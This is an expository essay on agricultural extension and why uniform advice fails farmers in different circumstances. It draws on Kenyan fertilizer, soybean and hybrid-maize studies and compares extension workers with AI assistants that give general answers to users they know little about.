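# Advising different users with one AI assistant: lessons from agricultural extension

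## Agricultural extension and the problem of advising many different people

Agricultural extension services give farmers advice and training, usually drawn from research. Most countries with a sizeable farm sector have such a service. For more than a century, these services have faced the same difficulty that AI assistants now face, because a single source has to advise many people in different circumstances while knowing only a little about each. Extension workers have recommended the same seed, fertilizer and sprays to farmers with different soil, cash, labour and markets, and researchers have had decades to study the results.

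Mukembo and Edwards (2015), in *Agricultural Extension in Sub-Saharan Africa During and After Its Colonial Era*, trace the word "extension" to the adult-education courses that Oxford and Cambridge began in 1867 to extend their work beyond the universities. American agricultural colleges took up the word, while the British and the Germans speak of advisory work, which implies that the expert advises and the farmer chooses. Governments in most developing countries have had the narrower aim of getting farmers to use new technology and raise yields. They have often judged an extension service by its rate of *adoption*, meaning how many farmers decide to use what it recommends.

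### Who gives the advice, and how it reaches a farm

Anderson and Feder (2004), in *Agricultural Extension*, estimate that there are nearly a million extension workers worldwide, more than nine in ten of them in developing countries. Most are public employees, who work for state universities in the United States and for agriculture ministries or local governments in much of Africa and Asia. Seed and chemical dealers, companies that buy crops, charities and farmers' associations also advise farmers. A dealer earns money on the product he recommends, while a company that buys the harvest gains when the harvest is good, so its interests are closer to the farmer's.

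Public services have mostly given *general recommendations*, the same advice for everyone in a large area. A *tailored recommendation* depends on recorded facts about the farmer or the place. Anderson and Feder point out that news about prices or cropping patterns spreads freely, so it is hard to charge for, while an adviser can withhold a fertilizer recommendation for a particular field until the farmer pays. Farmers who cannot pay will therefore tend to get general recommendations, unless the state or a charity pays for tailored ones.

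Advice usually starts at a research station, where scientists test crops and practices under controlled conditions. If a new maize variety yields well there for several seasons, the scientists recommend it, along with an amount of fertilizer, a plant spacing and a date to plant by. Specialists teach the recommendation to extension agents, who hold village meetings, plant demonstration plots and visit some of the farms. Many services also choose a few *contact farmers* (or "lead farmers"), who meet the agent regularly and pass the advice on to their neighbours.

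Advice loses detail as it passes from one person to the next. Davis, Makhija and Spielman (2021), in *Agricultural Extension and Rural Advisory Services*, describe research in Malawi that followed one technique, pit planting, from researchers to agents to lead farmers to ordinary farmers. Most of the loss occurred between the agents and the lead farmers. Agents had probably taught some points badly, and lead farmers had paid attention to some details and missed others.

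According to Anderson (2007) in *Agricultural Advisory Services*, extension is meant both to help farmers adopt technology and to tell researchers what stands in the farmers' way, so that they can adapt the technology. Reporting to researchers has generally gone worse. In most developing countries, researchers work for a separate organisation, have higher status than extension agents and get recognition from other scientists, so they give little weight to an agent's report that farmers dislike a variety.

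### A short chronology

Itinerant farm teachers worked in several European countries in the nineteenth century, after potato blight and vineyard pests had shown how much a harvest could depend on timely knowledge. The United States built the most influential national system. Congress endowed agricultural colleges in 1862, added experiment stations in 1887, and in 1914 passed the Smith-Lever Act, under which the colleges and the federal Department of Agriculture ran extension jointly. By then, American extension already relied heavily on demonstration. University of Maine Cooperative Extension quotes Seaman Knapp, the best-known promoter of demonstration, as saying that "what a man does himself, he cannot doubt".

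By the same year most British colonies had departments of agriculture. Colonial extension in Africa served export production above all, and according to Mukembo and Edwards, it assumed that every innovation suited every farmer, whatever the farmer's means or customs. Officials rarely asked farmers for their opinions and often used coercion. In what is now Zimbabwe, the government ran one service that brought technology and marketing help to white commercial farmers and another for black farmers that was largely concerned with keeping order. After independence, the new states kept extension inside their ministries, and many kept it centralised.

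Those ministries then helped spread the Green Revolution of the 1960s and 1970s, when improved crop varieties, grown with fertilizer and irrigation, raised yields sharply in parts of Asia and Latin America. General recommendations could do a lot of good in this period. Kenya's Ministry of Agriculture and Livestock Development, in its *Kenya Agricultural Sector Extension Policy* (2023), counts the spread of hybrid maize in the late 1960s and early 1970s among the country's notable extension successes.

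From 1975 the World Bank promoted the *Training and Visit system*, in which trained agents took fixed messages to selected farmers on a schedule. Anderson and Feder report that it had reached more than 70 countries by 1995, while *The rise and fall of training and visit extension* gives a figure of over 50 up to 1998. Governments dropped it mainly because they could not afford to keep it running. Meanwhile, discontent with uniform advice had grown. In the 1980s and 1990s researchers and charities turned to *participatory research*, in which farmers help to choose the problem, run the test or judge the result. The Kenyan ministry records that its older public service was perceived as "top-down, paternalistic, uniform".

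Phones brought the next change. *Agricultural Extension Services* (Davis, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) reports that the number of digital advisory services worldwide grew almost tenfold between 2009 and 2019, and that 46 percent of farmers in a recent Kenyan survey used one. The newest are AI advisers such as the non-profit Digital Green's Farmer.Chat, which answers farmers' questions by text, voice and image in several local languages. But in the foreword to the *Draft Kenya Agricultural Data, Information and Digital Policy* (Ministry of Agriculture and Livestock Development, 2026), the minister and the chair of the county governors complain that the country's many platforms hold fragmented data and do not work together.

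### How few agents there are

The number of farms each agent serves limits how well the agent can know any one of them. Estimates of this number vary, partly because some are based on farmers and others on families or households.

| Place | Per extension agent | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Latin America, public services | 100–831 farmers | Davis |
| Bangladesh | 900–2,000 farm families | Davis |
| India | about 1,150 farmers | Pethe |
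| Kenya | 1,093 households, or about 5,000 farmers | Kanyadudi; Pethe |
| Mozambique, public service | 3,000 households | Davis |
| Liberia | 1,000–5,000 farmers | Davis |
| Nigeria | 6,466 farm families | Trust Radio |

The table draws on Davis's *Comparison of National Extension Systems*, Pethe's *An Agronomist in Every Pocket* (2026), and two news items, Kanyadudi's *Invest in agriculture extension services for overall growth* (2024) and Trust Radio's *1 extension worker for 6,466 farmers worrisome* (2025). The two Kenyan figures are far apart. Pethe also puts the number of active public officers in Kenya at 3,000 to 5,000, and the 2019 census found about 6.4 million farming households, or roughly 1,300 to 2,100 households per officer. The figure of 5,000 farmers per officer therefore looks too high, unless it counts every individual who farms. The government aims to have one agent for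 every 600 farmers by 2029, which would take nearly 11,000 agents even if "farmers" means households.

An agent who visited one household on each of 220 working days a year would need about five years to see every household once at Kanyadudi's ratio, and 29 years at the Nigerian ratio. So most farmers never meet an agent. According to survey figures from the UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), extension reached 6 percent of farm households in Nigeria in 2013, 32 percent in Ethiopia in 2012 and 41 percent in Malawi in 2011.

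The farmers an agent meets are also unrepresentative. Anderson and Feder note that when agents have to choose, they prefer larger-scale, better-equipped and more innovative farmers, who can offer some payment in kind and are likely to produce results worth showing. Pethe cites research from India in which large farmers were 22 times as likely to hear from a government officer as farmers with less than a hectare. Advice given to these favoured farmers also spreads less well, because people are slower to copy a neighbour whose farm is nothing like their own.

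### What an outsider cannot see

A *smallholder* is a farmer who works a small plot, often partly to feed the household. Before the rains, a smallholder with one hectare of maize, for example, must decide whether to buy hybrid seed or plant grain she saved from last year, whether to use fertilizer and how much, and whether to plant with the first rain or wait in case a dry spell follows. An extension agent can answer each question with advice that is agronomically sound in general but wrong for her farm.

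In an invented example, a bag of fertilizer costs $40 and adds 300 kilograms of maize in a normal year and nothing in a dry one, and one year in four is dry. A farmer who sells at 25 cents a kilogram gets $75 for the extra maize in a normal year, or about $56 averaged over all years, so the bag earns her $16. Another farmer lives far from the market and gets only 15 cents after transport. Her average return is about $34, so she loses $6 on the same bag. A third lives beside the road and sells at 25 cents, but she has no cash at planting time and borrows at 50 percent for the season, so the bag costs her $60 and she loses about $4. An agronomist who measured only yield would have recorded the same response on all three farms. Even the first farmer loses the full $40 one year in four, and if that money was meant for food, she may sensibly decide not to buy the fertilizer.

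The example assumes uniform soil, but soil varies within every real district. Anderson and Feder list soil, elevation, microclimate and farmers' means and capabilities among the things that vary within a single area. Labour can also be short when it is needed, since a second weeding may fall in the weeks when the farmer works for wages on someone else's land. A tenant who could lose the plot next year has little reason to pay for manure or terraces that repay their cost slowly. A household may also have more than one farmer. Its head, often a man, may attend the meeting while his wife does the weeding. Davis reports that women in Tanzania have limited access to land and to the credit they would need for modern inputs.

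An *unstated constraint* is a limit on what someone can do that nobody has told the adviser about. Pethe imagines a present-day Kenyan farmer who photographs her damaged maize and asks an AI app about it in Kikuyu. The app correctly identifies fall armyworm and recommends a chemical spray, but she cannot afford it.

Extension services could have asked about costs more often than they did. Davis, Gandhi and colleagues criticise recommending whatever raises yields on test plots. They point out that farmers care about profit and risk, and lose trust in advisers who ignore both. Their chapter cites a review of 41 rigorously evaluated extension programmes, of which only 12 significantly improved yields or profits. Advice that didn't suit the farmers may be one reason, but weak teaching, missing inputs or small differences between the old and new practices could also explain the result.

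### The same problem in an AI assistant

An AI assistant is a computer program that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, a very large set of numbers that a developer first adjusts to predict the text in a huge collection of writing. The developer then trains the model on human judgements, often by asking people which of two answers to the same request is better. Everyone who uses the product gets the same model, trained on the pooled preferences of many people.

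Those users differ at least as much as farmers in a district do, and a typical request reveals little about the person making it. Someone who asks how to get rid of mould on a bedroom wall may own the house or rent it, may have asthma, and may have a thousand dollars to spend or twenty. Unless the user mentions these things or the product has stored them from an earlier conversation, the assistant has to base its answer on what is usual among people who ask. The answer is then a general recommendation, even if its tone is friendly and personal.

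The assistant can hold a separate conversation with every user far more easily than an agent with a thousand households can. In that conversation it can ask a *clarifying question*, which is a question asked before advising to learn something that could change the advice. The main drawback is that such questions take the user's time and patience, though asking Pethe's farmer what she could spend would have taken only one sentence.

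An extension agent can walk into the field and may notice the yellow leaves, the steep slope and the absence of hired help without the farmer having to know that these matter. A photograph can show an assistant some of this, but only what the user thought to photograph. The agent also has a local reputation and may meet the people he advised at the next market. This puts only limited pressure on him, since Anderson and Feder found that public services seldom gave farmers any means of holding agents to account, and managers counted activities because they could not easily measure results. But an agent who stays in the district will see some of the failed crops. A farmer who takes an assistant's advice at planting learns months later whether it worked, and the developer has no record of the harvest unless she reports it.

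## Why trial results did not carry over to ordinary farms

Researchers usually base a farm recommendation on a *yield gain*, which is the difference between the harvest from a plot with the new seed or fertilizer and the harvest from a *control plot* alongside without it. Farmers who later bought the same inputs often gained less than the trials had led them to expect. Part of this shortfall comes from how researchers run trials and calculate the gain, and a study in Kenya has measured how large that part can be.

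Farms generally yield less than trial plots, in rich countries as well as poor ones. *Genetic and non-genetic long-term trends of 12 different crops* compares Germany's official variety trials with national farm averages and reports that farm yields were 23 percent lower for winter wheat and 43 percent lower for winter rye. Advice based on trials can still be right for a farm with lower yields. If a new variety adds half a tonne both on the trial plot and on the farm, the recommendation holds, but it fails if the gain shrinks or disappears on the farm.

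### From trial plot to recommendation

After testing an input on a research station, scientists usually try it on some farms. They choose a district and some villages, then look for farmers who will keep the plots weeded and stay in the trial to the end. Often they ask extension agents or villagers to suggest good ones. Someone then picks a field, preferably flat and free of trees. The researchers supply the inputs, set the plant spacing and often the planting date, and visit to check the work. At harvest they weigh the crop from the middle of each small plot and scale the result up to a hectare. They may leave out plots that failed for reasons unrelated to the input. If the average gain is worth comfortably more than the input costs, they recommend it.

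These choices make sense for a scientist with a small budget who wants to know whether a fertilizer works, but together they produce a figure for well-tended plots on which the crop survived. In *Reconciling yield gains in agronomic trials with returns under African smallholder conditions*, Laajaj, Macours and colleagues (2020) reviewed 16 papers from 2018 on farm trials in low- and middle-income countries. Few of the research teams had picked farmers at random. The vast majority had supplied inputs or technical help beyond what they were testing, and almost half had excluded some plots. Farmers often dropped out of trials that ran for several seasons, and no paper corrected for this. Many of the papers still ended with recommendations for extension services or farmers. In *Targeting, bias, and expected impact of complex innovations on developing-country agriculture*, Haile, Azzarri and colleagues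 (2017) likewise observe that organisations often promote a technology widely after trials on research stations or with self-selected farmers, with very little testing in real conditions.

### The trials in western Kenya

To find out how much these choices matter, Laajaj and colleagues used trials that the International Institute of Tropical Agriculture ran in 48 villages of Siaya County in 2014 and 2015. They analysed results from 336 farmers, four growing maize and three growing soybean in each village. Another three per village grew the two crops together, but mistakes in applying the inputs made their results hard to interpret.

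Each farmer hosted six plots of 4.5 by 5 metres for three seasons. Some plots got a "best-bet" package that agronomists had based on earlier work in the region, and others served as controls. The maize package combined mineral fertilizer with worm compost. The soybean package combined phosphorus fertilizer with an inoculant, a coating of bacteria on the seed that helps the plant take nitrogen from the air. *The Complexity of Multidimensional Learning in Agriculture* (Laajaj and Macours, 2024) reports gains on the trial plots that looked excellent, at 950 kilograms an acre for maize and 283 for soybean, or roughly 2,350 and 700 kilograms a hectare.

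The farmers prepared the land and weeded it, following the researchers' guidelines. An agronomist led the planting, thinning, fertilizing and harvesting. A local contact visited weekly to check that the farmers had done their share, and the researchers provided pesticide if pests appeared.

The researchers recruited two groups of farmers to compare. In each village, they asked a public meeting to nominate five good farmers who would be interested in taking part, which is a common way to fill a trial. They drew another five at random from a list of all the village's farmers. To record how participants managed their other fields, agronomists and contact persons scored weeds, land preparation and Striga, a parasitic plant common in the region, on both the trial plots and each farmer's adjacent land.

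Laajaj and colleagues argue that asking ordinary farmers to use the package in their ordinary way and weighing the harvest would not work, because asking a farmer to use it on one of her fields turns that field into a trial. They instead estimated how the gain varied across the trial plots with management, soil and the farmer's characteristics, then predicted the gain for a representative farmer in the village, on her own fields and with her usual care. Villages had 85 farmers on average and only five nominees, so the randomly chosen farmers received about 94 percent of the weight in defining "representative".

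### What changed the gain

Some of the difference between trial and farm results came from how agronomists calculate yields. They often count the plants still standing and scale the yield up to what a full stand would have given, so a plot with two-thirds of its plants and a harvest of 600 kilograms is recorded as 900. In the Kenyan trials, 15 percent of the maize plants and 33 percent of the soybean plants were missing. The standard calculation also drops plots with no harvest at all, which were 11 percent of the maize plots and 12 percent of the soybean plots. In one season, animals caused about a third of these failures. An agronomist may discard such plots because fertilizer does not prevent animal damage, but the farmer has still paid for the fertilizer.

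When Laajaj and colleagues undid both corrections, average yields fell by 30 percent for maize and 52 percent for soybean. The soybean gain fell in proportion, because plants had died about equally often with and without the package. The maize gain hardly changed, because about 91 percent of plants had survived on fertilized plots, compared with 79 percent on control plots. The fertilizer may have held back the Striga. Scaling yields up to a full stand had therefore hidden one of the fertilizer's benefits.

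Farmers managed their trial plots better than their other land by every measure the researchers took. Nominated farmers and those chosen at random managed their plots about equally well, so the visits, the guidelines and the farmers' extra effort on a trial probably account for most of the difference. A weeded plot responds more strongly to fertilizer, and the predicted gain for both crops was smaller at ordinary levels of care.

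The choice of field had a less predictable effect. Farmers' trial fields were more likely than their other fields to be of low quality and to have Striga, but they were also closer to the house and more likely to have had fertilizer the season before. The maize package worked worse on these fields than it would have on the farmers' other land, so on this count the trial understated the gain for maize, while it overstated the gain for soybean. The correction for field choice is only partial, because the researchers had soil samples only from the trial fields and relied on farmers' survey answers to describe the others.

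Differences in skill and wealth between nominated and ordinary farmers had no sizeable effect once the researchers had accounted for management and soil. This is a little surprising, given how often people attribute trial results to hand-picked farmers. The finding may apply only to trials like these, in which an agronomist made most of the decisions where a farmer's skill would have mattered.

The table shows the effect of the adjustments, in order, on the value-cost ratio, which is the value of the extra crop for each dollar spent on the package. Prices and input costs stay the same, so the ratio changes only with the yield gain.

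| Adjustment | Maize | Soybean |
|---|---|---|
| None (agronomists' calculation) | 3.9 | 12.5 |
| Count missing plants and failed plots | 4.0 | 6.3 |
| Then assume ordinary management | falls | falls |
| Then assume ordinary fields | rises | falls |
| Then assume ordinary skills and wealth | little change | little change |
| Result after all adjustments | 4.2 | 0.6 |

After all the adjustments, the soybean gain fell to about a twentieth of its original size and was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The maize gain rose slightly overall. Laajaj and colleagues predict that the maize package would cover its cost for about 85 percent of farmers and the soybean package for 47 percent.

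Farmers dropping out is another source of error. The table omits it because the researchers had already corrected for it by estimating the missing harvests. Farmers who missed at least one season had lower yields and smaller gains than those who completed all three. If the researchers had kept only the farmers who finished, they would have overstated the maize gain by 28 percent and the soybean gain by 64 percent. Reports differ on how many farmers dropped out. Laajaj and colleagues say that 67 percent of the maize group and 59 percent of the soybean group missed a season. Laajaj and Macours report that between 84 and 91 percent of all participants took part in each season, which would mean that at most 35 percent ever missed one. The higher count may include farmers who planted but had no usable harvest.

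The 0.6 for soybean assumes that a farmer who buys the package will go on managing her land much as she does now. If she weeds more carefully because she has paid for fertilizer, or puts the package on the field that suits it best, she will do better than predicted. But the ratios leave out the extra labour needed to apply the inputs and bring in a bigger harvest, so true returns are lower for both crops.

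Later results from the same project suggest that farmers adjust slowly. *The Complexity of Multidimensional Learning in Agriculture* (2026), the published version of Laajaj and Macours's paper, reports that farmers who had hosted the trials kept increasing their use of the new inputs on their own land, though their profits did not benefit for several seasons. *Improving Measurement of Farmers Skills in Western Kenya*, a summary from J-PAL, a network of development economists, reports that in the first season their profits were about $9 lower than those of similar farmers in villages without trials, who earned between $59 and $84. A new input can require other changes, such as how many seeds to plant in each hole, and farmers made mistakes while working these out. They were trying several inputs at once, so these results do not directly test the soybean prediction.

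### Why a fixed discount does not work

Agronomists have long known that trials overstate how well a technology will perform on ordinary farms, and they use rules of thumb to adjust for this. One is to assume that farmers can attain yields 5 to 30 percent below the potential. Another is to recommend an input only if it returns at least twice its cost.

If the soybean gain in the Kenyan trials is discounted by 30 percent, the package still returns almost nine times its cost and passes the second test. Only a discount above 84 percent would bring the return below twice its cost. But any discount above 49 percent would also disqualify the maize package, which is in fact profitable, so no single discount gives the right answer for both crops.

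A larger sample would not help, because a fixed discount lowers every result in the same proportion and cannot change their order. In the trials, soybean looked three times as good an investment as maize, but on ordinary farms, according to the adjusted figures, maize was seven times as good as soybean. An extension service that ranked the two packages by discounted trial results would have promoted the wrong one first.

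This study covered only two packages in one Kenyan county, and the adjustments may well be smaller elsewhere. But it shows that the errors can go in either direction. Researchers who discount every trial result to be safe will sometimes reject an input that would have served most farmers well.

### Who controls a trial on a farm

"On-farm trial" can mean anything from a scientist renting a corner of a field to a farmer running her own experiment. *Resource-Poor Farmer Participation in Research* (Biggs, 1989) compared programmes in nine countries of Latin America, Africa and Asia and distinguished four types by how scientists and farmers divide the work. The questions in the last column follow from that division.

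| Type | What scientists control | What farmers control | Question it can answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractual | Design, inputs, management | Little; they lend land or labour | Does the input work on this soil and in this climate? |
| Consultative | Diagnosis, priorities, design | They describe problems at the start and judge the result at the end | Does the scientists' solution suit the problem farmers described? |
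| Collaborative | A share of every decision | A share of every decision, season after season | What is worth testing under farmers' conditions, and how? |
| Collegial | Advice and materials | What to test and how to run the site | What do farmers who experiment for themselves find useful? |

Biggs's example of the contractual type is a soil-fertility project that began in Bangladesh in 1957 and grew into many fertilizer and variety trials across the country. Consultative trials were the most common type in the nine countries he studied. He compares them to a visit to the doctor, since the farmer reports the symptoms and the scientist decides on the treatment. In a collaborative programme in Zimbabwe, farmers persuaded researchers to lay out a trial in strips instead of randomized blocks, because strips made the treatments easier to compare. Biggs found no whole programme of the collegial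 type, only scattered cases, such as Zimbabwean researchers who left trial ploughs with farmers between seasons so that the farmers could experiment on their own.

The Kenyan maize and soybean trials were towards the contractual end. The farmers provided land and did much of the work, but they did not choose the inputs or the planting date.

Farmers' role grew over time in almost half of the programmes Biggs compared, changed little in about a third, and shrank in the rest. In Ecuador, researchers who had started by consulting farmers increasingly worked with "good collaborators", who reliably carried out trials as required. Zimbabwe's Agronomy Institute first gave farmers major responsibility for its trials, but so many failed or gave erratic results that the institute moved its own staff into the villages and cut the share of trials that farmers managed. This was reasonable, because the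 institute had found little technology ready for poor farmers to adapt and needed tighter experiments to develop some. But a programme judged on clean data will keep choosing farmers who produce it, and its results will apply less and less to other farmers.

### The case for controlled trials

If fertilized maize does badly on a farm, the cause may be the fertilizer, the weeds or late planting. A controlled trial holds the weeds and the planting date constant, so any difference between the plots is due to the fertilizer. Plant breeders and soil scientists need that information, and they can't get it by watching farmers.

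A dispute over *agroforestry*, the practice of growing trees among crops, shows what happens without such control. In Malawi, Coe, Njoloma and Sinclair compared maize yields on plots with and without soil-improving trees, on farms that had used the trees for at least four years. Sileshi and Akinnifesi (2017), in *Comments on Coe et al. (2019)*, objected that the plots without trees were not a proper control because some had received full fertilizer, some a little fertilizer or manure, and some nothing. These plots yielded about 2.7 tonnes a hectare, whereas control plots in Malawi typically yield about 1 tonne. Trees will look less useful beside well-fertilized maize than beside maize with no inputs. The trees also ranged from three years old to more than thirty. Sileshi and Akinnifesi wanted to compare each plot with unfertilized maize under the same management, or to analyse the fertilized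 plots separately.

Coe, Njoloma and Sinclair (2017), in *To Control or Not to Control*, replied that farmers plant, weed and fertilize a field differently when it has trees, and that these changes are part of adopting trees. If researchers impose the same management on plots with and without trees, they measure something that no farmer will experience. Coe and colleagues had set out to study the variation that Sileshi and Akinnifesi wanted to remove. Even among the 51 farms that fertilized both plots and grew gliricidia, one of the tree species, maize did better with the trees on 35 and worse on 16.

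Both sides have a point because they are asking different questions. Sileshi and Akinnifesi ask how the trees affect the maize. Coe and colleagues ask how a farmer's maize harvest changes when she adopts trees, which is closer to what an extension agent has to tell her. But their comparison, unlike a controlled trial, would understate the trees' benefit if farmers had planted them on their worst plots. Farmers said the two plots were comparable, but Coe and colleagues concede that nobody checked what the farmers meant by that.

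Neither comparison measures what a typical farmer would gain, since the farms in Malawi belonged to people who had already chosen to plant trees. To measure that, researchers would need to choose farmers at random and account for the extra care that trial plots receive. Similarly, a developer who tests an AI assistant only on scripted questions learns little about what real users leave out. Few teams can afford to repeat the whole Kenyan exercise, so Laajaj and colleagues suggest publishing the gain both with and without the corrections for missing plants and failed plots as a cheaper first step. Researchers who make those corrections already have the numbers, and in the Kenyan soybean trials this step alone would have halved the reported gain.

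## How advice that is right on average can be wrong for many

Even if a trial measured exactly the average gain on ordinary farms, it could lead to bad advice for some of them. A service that recommends whatever does best on average will mislead farmers whose circumstances are far from average. The harm depends on how many such farmers there are and how much better they would have done with different advice.

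### The cost of uniform advice

Call the action that an adviser recommends *a*. In farming it might be a full package of seed and fertilizer, a small dose of fertilizer, or no purchase at all. *X* stands for the circumstances of the person who gets the advice, such as her soil, her cash and her distance from a market. The payoff, *v(a, X)*, is what a person in those circumstances can expect to gain from that action. E means the average over everyone the adviser serves, and max over *a* means the highest value that any available action gives. The cost of giving everyone the same advice is then:

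E[maxₐ v(a, X)] − maxₐ E[v(a, X)]

For the first term, the adviser picks the best action for each person and averages the payoffs. For the second, the adviser averages each action's payoff over everyone and picks the action with the highest average. The same calculation applies to an AI assistant, with *X* standing for everything about the user that could change the answer.

In a hypothetical district, three-quarters of farmers have cash at planting time and a quarter do not. Those without cash must borrow at high interest to buy a full package, and then have nothing left to hire help with the weeding.

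| Advice | Farmers with cash (75%) | Farmers without cash (25%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full package | 100 | −120 | 45 |
| Small dose | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best action for each farmer | 100 | 40 | 85 |

An adviser who must tell every farmer the same thing should recommend the full package, since its average gain is 45 and the alternative's is 40. Tailored advice averages 85, so uniform advice lowers the average gain by 40. The farmers without cash, a quarter of the total, bear all of this loss. Each of them loses 120 instead of gaining 40, a difference of 160, which comes to 40 when averaged over all farmers.

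Tailoring advice helps only when the best action differs from person to person, and a difference in payoff alone is not enough. If farmers without cash gained 50 from the package, it would be the best choice for everyone, and nobody would lose from uniform advice, even though the other farmers gained twice as much.

A small change in the mix of farmers can also reverse the advice. If 70 percent had cash, the package would average 34 and the adviser should recommend the small dose. The cost of uniformity would be 42, almost the same as before, but nobody would lose money. The 70 percent with cash would each miss out on 60. The formula gives a loss and a missed gain the same weight, which an adviser may not want to do. Even in the original district, recommending the small dose would lower the average payoff by only 5 and spare a quarter of the farmers a loss of 120.

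Farmers can also ignore advice. If those without cash can see that the package would ruin them, they will buy nothing. The average then rises to 75, and the cost of uniform advice falls from 40 to 10. They still miss the small dose, which nobody suggested. So the harm from uniform advice depends heavily on how well people judge their own situation, and economists have argued for years about how well Kenyan maize farmers judge theirs.

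### Fertilizer trials in Busia

Kenya's Ministry of Agriculture recommended that maize farmers plant hybrid seed, apply one fertilizer at planting, and add another as *top dressing* when the plants are knee-high. On experimental farms, hybrid seed and fertilizer had raised yields by 40 to 100 percent. Yet in Busia, a poor district in western Kenya, only 37 percent of farmers in one sample had ever used fertilizer. In *How High are Rates of Return to Fertilizer?*, Duflo, Kremer and Robinson (2008) tested whether the recommended inputs were profitable on the farmers' own land.

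They ran six trials over three years, starting in July 2000, with the Dutch charity International Child Support. They drew farmers at random from lists of parents at local schools to avoid hand-picked participants. On each farm, a field officer measured out three adjacent plots of 30 square metres. In the first trials, one plot got top dressing only, one got the ministry's full package, and the farmer planted the third with traditional seed and no fertilizer. The charity paid for the inputs and helped apply them and weigh the harvest, but the farmers otherwise worked the plots as usual. Later trials dropped the package and compared a quarter teaspoon of top dressing per planting hole, a half teaspoon, and the whole teaspoon the ministry recommended.

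The return on an input is the value of the extra maize minus the cost of the input, divided by the cost of the input. At a return of zero, the farmer just gets her money back. (The formula printed in the paper subtracts another 100 percentage points, evidently by mistake.)

| Treatment | Yield gain, mean | Yield gain, median | Return over the season, mean | Return over the season, median | Plots |
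|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ¼ teaspoon | 28% | 9% | 5% | −28% | 112 |
| ½ teaspoon | 48% | 24% | 36% | 24% | 202 |
| 1 teaspoon | 63% | 31% | −11% | −17% | 274 |
| Ministry's full package | 91% | 49% | −39% | −49% | 85 |

The ministry's package nearly doubled the average harvest, in line with the results from experimental farms. But the inputs cost so much that farmers would have lost 39 cents of every dollar they spent on them. In the Siaya soybean trials, by contrast, the yield gain itself almost disappeared under ordinary conditions.

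The profit on half a teaspoon and the loss on the package are both too large to put down to chance, but the loss on a whole teaspoon could be chance. The figure for a quarter-teaspoon is too imprecise to show much either way, though its median is still a useful warning against relying on the average. A few very good results pulled the average return up to slightly positive, but on at least half of the plots the farmer would have lost 28 percent or more of her money.

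### Why the highest yield is not the highest profit

Suppose half a teaspoon in every planting hole costs a farmer 100 shillings. According to the table, it brings her maize worth 136. A whole teaspoon costs 200 and brings maize worth about 178. The second half-teaspoon therefore costs her 100 shillings and earns about 42.

This calculation is rough, because the two doses were not always tested on the same farms or in the same seasons. In *Nudging Farmers to Use Fertilizer*, Duflo, Kremer and Robinson (2011) compared the doses more cleanly by looking at farmers who had tried both in the same season. On these farms, the second half-teaspoon added maize worth $11.61 an acre but cost $20.46, a loss of 43 percent, or about 52 percent after paying for the extra labour.

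An agronomist who wants the highest yield will keep adding fertilizer until more of it produces no extra maize. A farmer who wants the highest profit has to stop earlier, when the extra maize is no longer worth what the extra fertilizer costs. The gap between these two amounts grows as fertilizer becomes more expensive relative to maize. Suri and Udry (2022) report in a review of farm technology in Africa that fertilizer in some African countries costs well over twice as much as in the United States. A dose that is profitable on an American farm may therefore be far too large for a farm in one of those countries, even if the maize responds in the same way.

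Subsidies also change how much fertilizer a farmer should use. Duflo and colleagues calculate that if the government paid two-thirds of the price, the second half-teaspoon would earn the farmer a return of about 42 percent. Advice to use a whole teaspoon would then be right for her, although the extra maize would still be worth less than the full price of the extra fertilizer.

The ministry could have improved its advice by recommending half a teaspoon to everyone, which required no knowledge of individual farmers. Most of the loss in the table therefore comes from a badly chosen general recommendation. That loss does not show how much farmers would have gained from tailored recommendations, which depends on how much the best dose differs between farms.

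Duflo and colleagues looked for such differences and found few. Education, income, land and past use of fertilizer did not predict a farmer's return, and everything they had recorded about the farmers, including where they lived, together explained only 8 percent of the variation in returns. Among the 61 farmers who took part in two trials, a good return in the first did not predict a good one in the second. But each return was the difference between two harvests from very small plots, and a few damaged plants could change it a lot, so the researchers could easily have missed large differences between farms.

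### Who would gain from hybrid maize

Around the time of these trials, many economists thought farmers were leaving profitable innovations "sitting on the shelf", as Macours (2024) recalled twenty years later in lecture slides. *Selection and Comparative Advantage in Technology Adoption* (Suri, 2011) offered a simpler explanation for why some farmers did not plant hybrid maize. The average gain was high, but gains and costs differed between farmers, and hybrid maize was not profitable for those who did not plant it.

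A working-paper version, Suri (2009), describes surveys of just over 1,200 households across Kenya's maize-growing areas in 1997 and 2004. The share planting hybrid maize stayed about the same, yet at least 30 percent of households started or stopped planting it between surveys. About 90 percent had planted it at some time, so few can have been unaware of it.

A survey records what a farmer harvested with the seed she chose, but Suri also needed to know what the farmer would have harvested with the other kind. Suri divided the households into those that planted hybrid in both years, in neither year, only in the first, and only in the second. She assumed that each farmer had a fixed general productivity, which raised her yield with any seed, and a fixed advantage or disadvantage with hybrid. Households that switched had harvests from both kinds of seed. By comparing all four groups in both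 years, Suri estimated how a farmer's advantage with hybrid was related to her yield without it. The relationship was negative, meaning that farmers with the lowest yields from ordinary seed had the most to gain from hybrid. Suri used this relationship to predict the gain for farmers who had never switched.

The average gross return was 60 percent, measured as extra yield after allowing for differences in other inputs. Some farmers would have gained as much as 150 percent, while for many others the return was close to zero or negative.

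| Farmers | Gross return to hybrid | Suri's explanation of their choice |
|---|---|---|
| Never planted it | about 150% | Too far from sellers of seed and fertilizer |
| Always planted it | Lower, but still high | The gain covered the cost |
| Switched | about zero | Small changes in cost or access decided it |

These are gross returns because they leave out the cost of getting the seed. The farmers who never planted hybrid, about a fifth of the sample, lived further from suppliers, roads and public transport. Seed sold at the same price across the country, so a seller in a remote area could not charge more to cover the cost of transporting it there. Advice to plant hybrid would have been agronomically sound but of little practical help to these farmers. It would have made little difference to the farmers who switched, whether or not they followed it.

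Suri also calculated the average return with three standard methods, and the results differed widely. Comparing households that planted hybrid with those that did not gave 50 to 100 percent. Comparing the same household in different years gave about 9 percent, because this method relies on the households that switched. A third method, which used distance from a fertilizer seller to predict who would plant hybrid, gave 150 to 200 percent. It mainly captures the gain for farmers whom distance had deterred from planting hybrid. A ministry that relied on any one of these averages would have based its advice to all farmers on the returns of one group.

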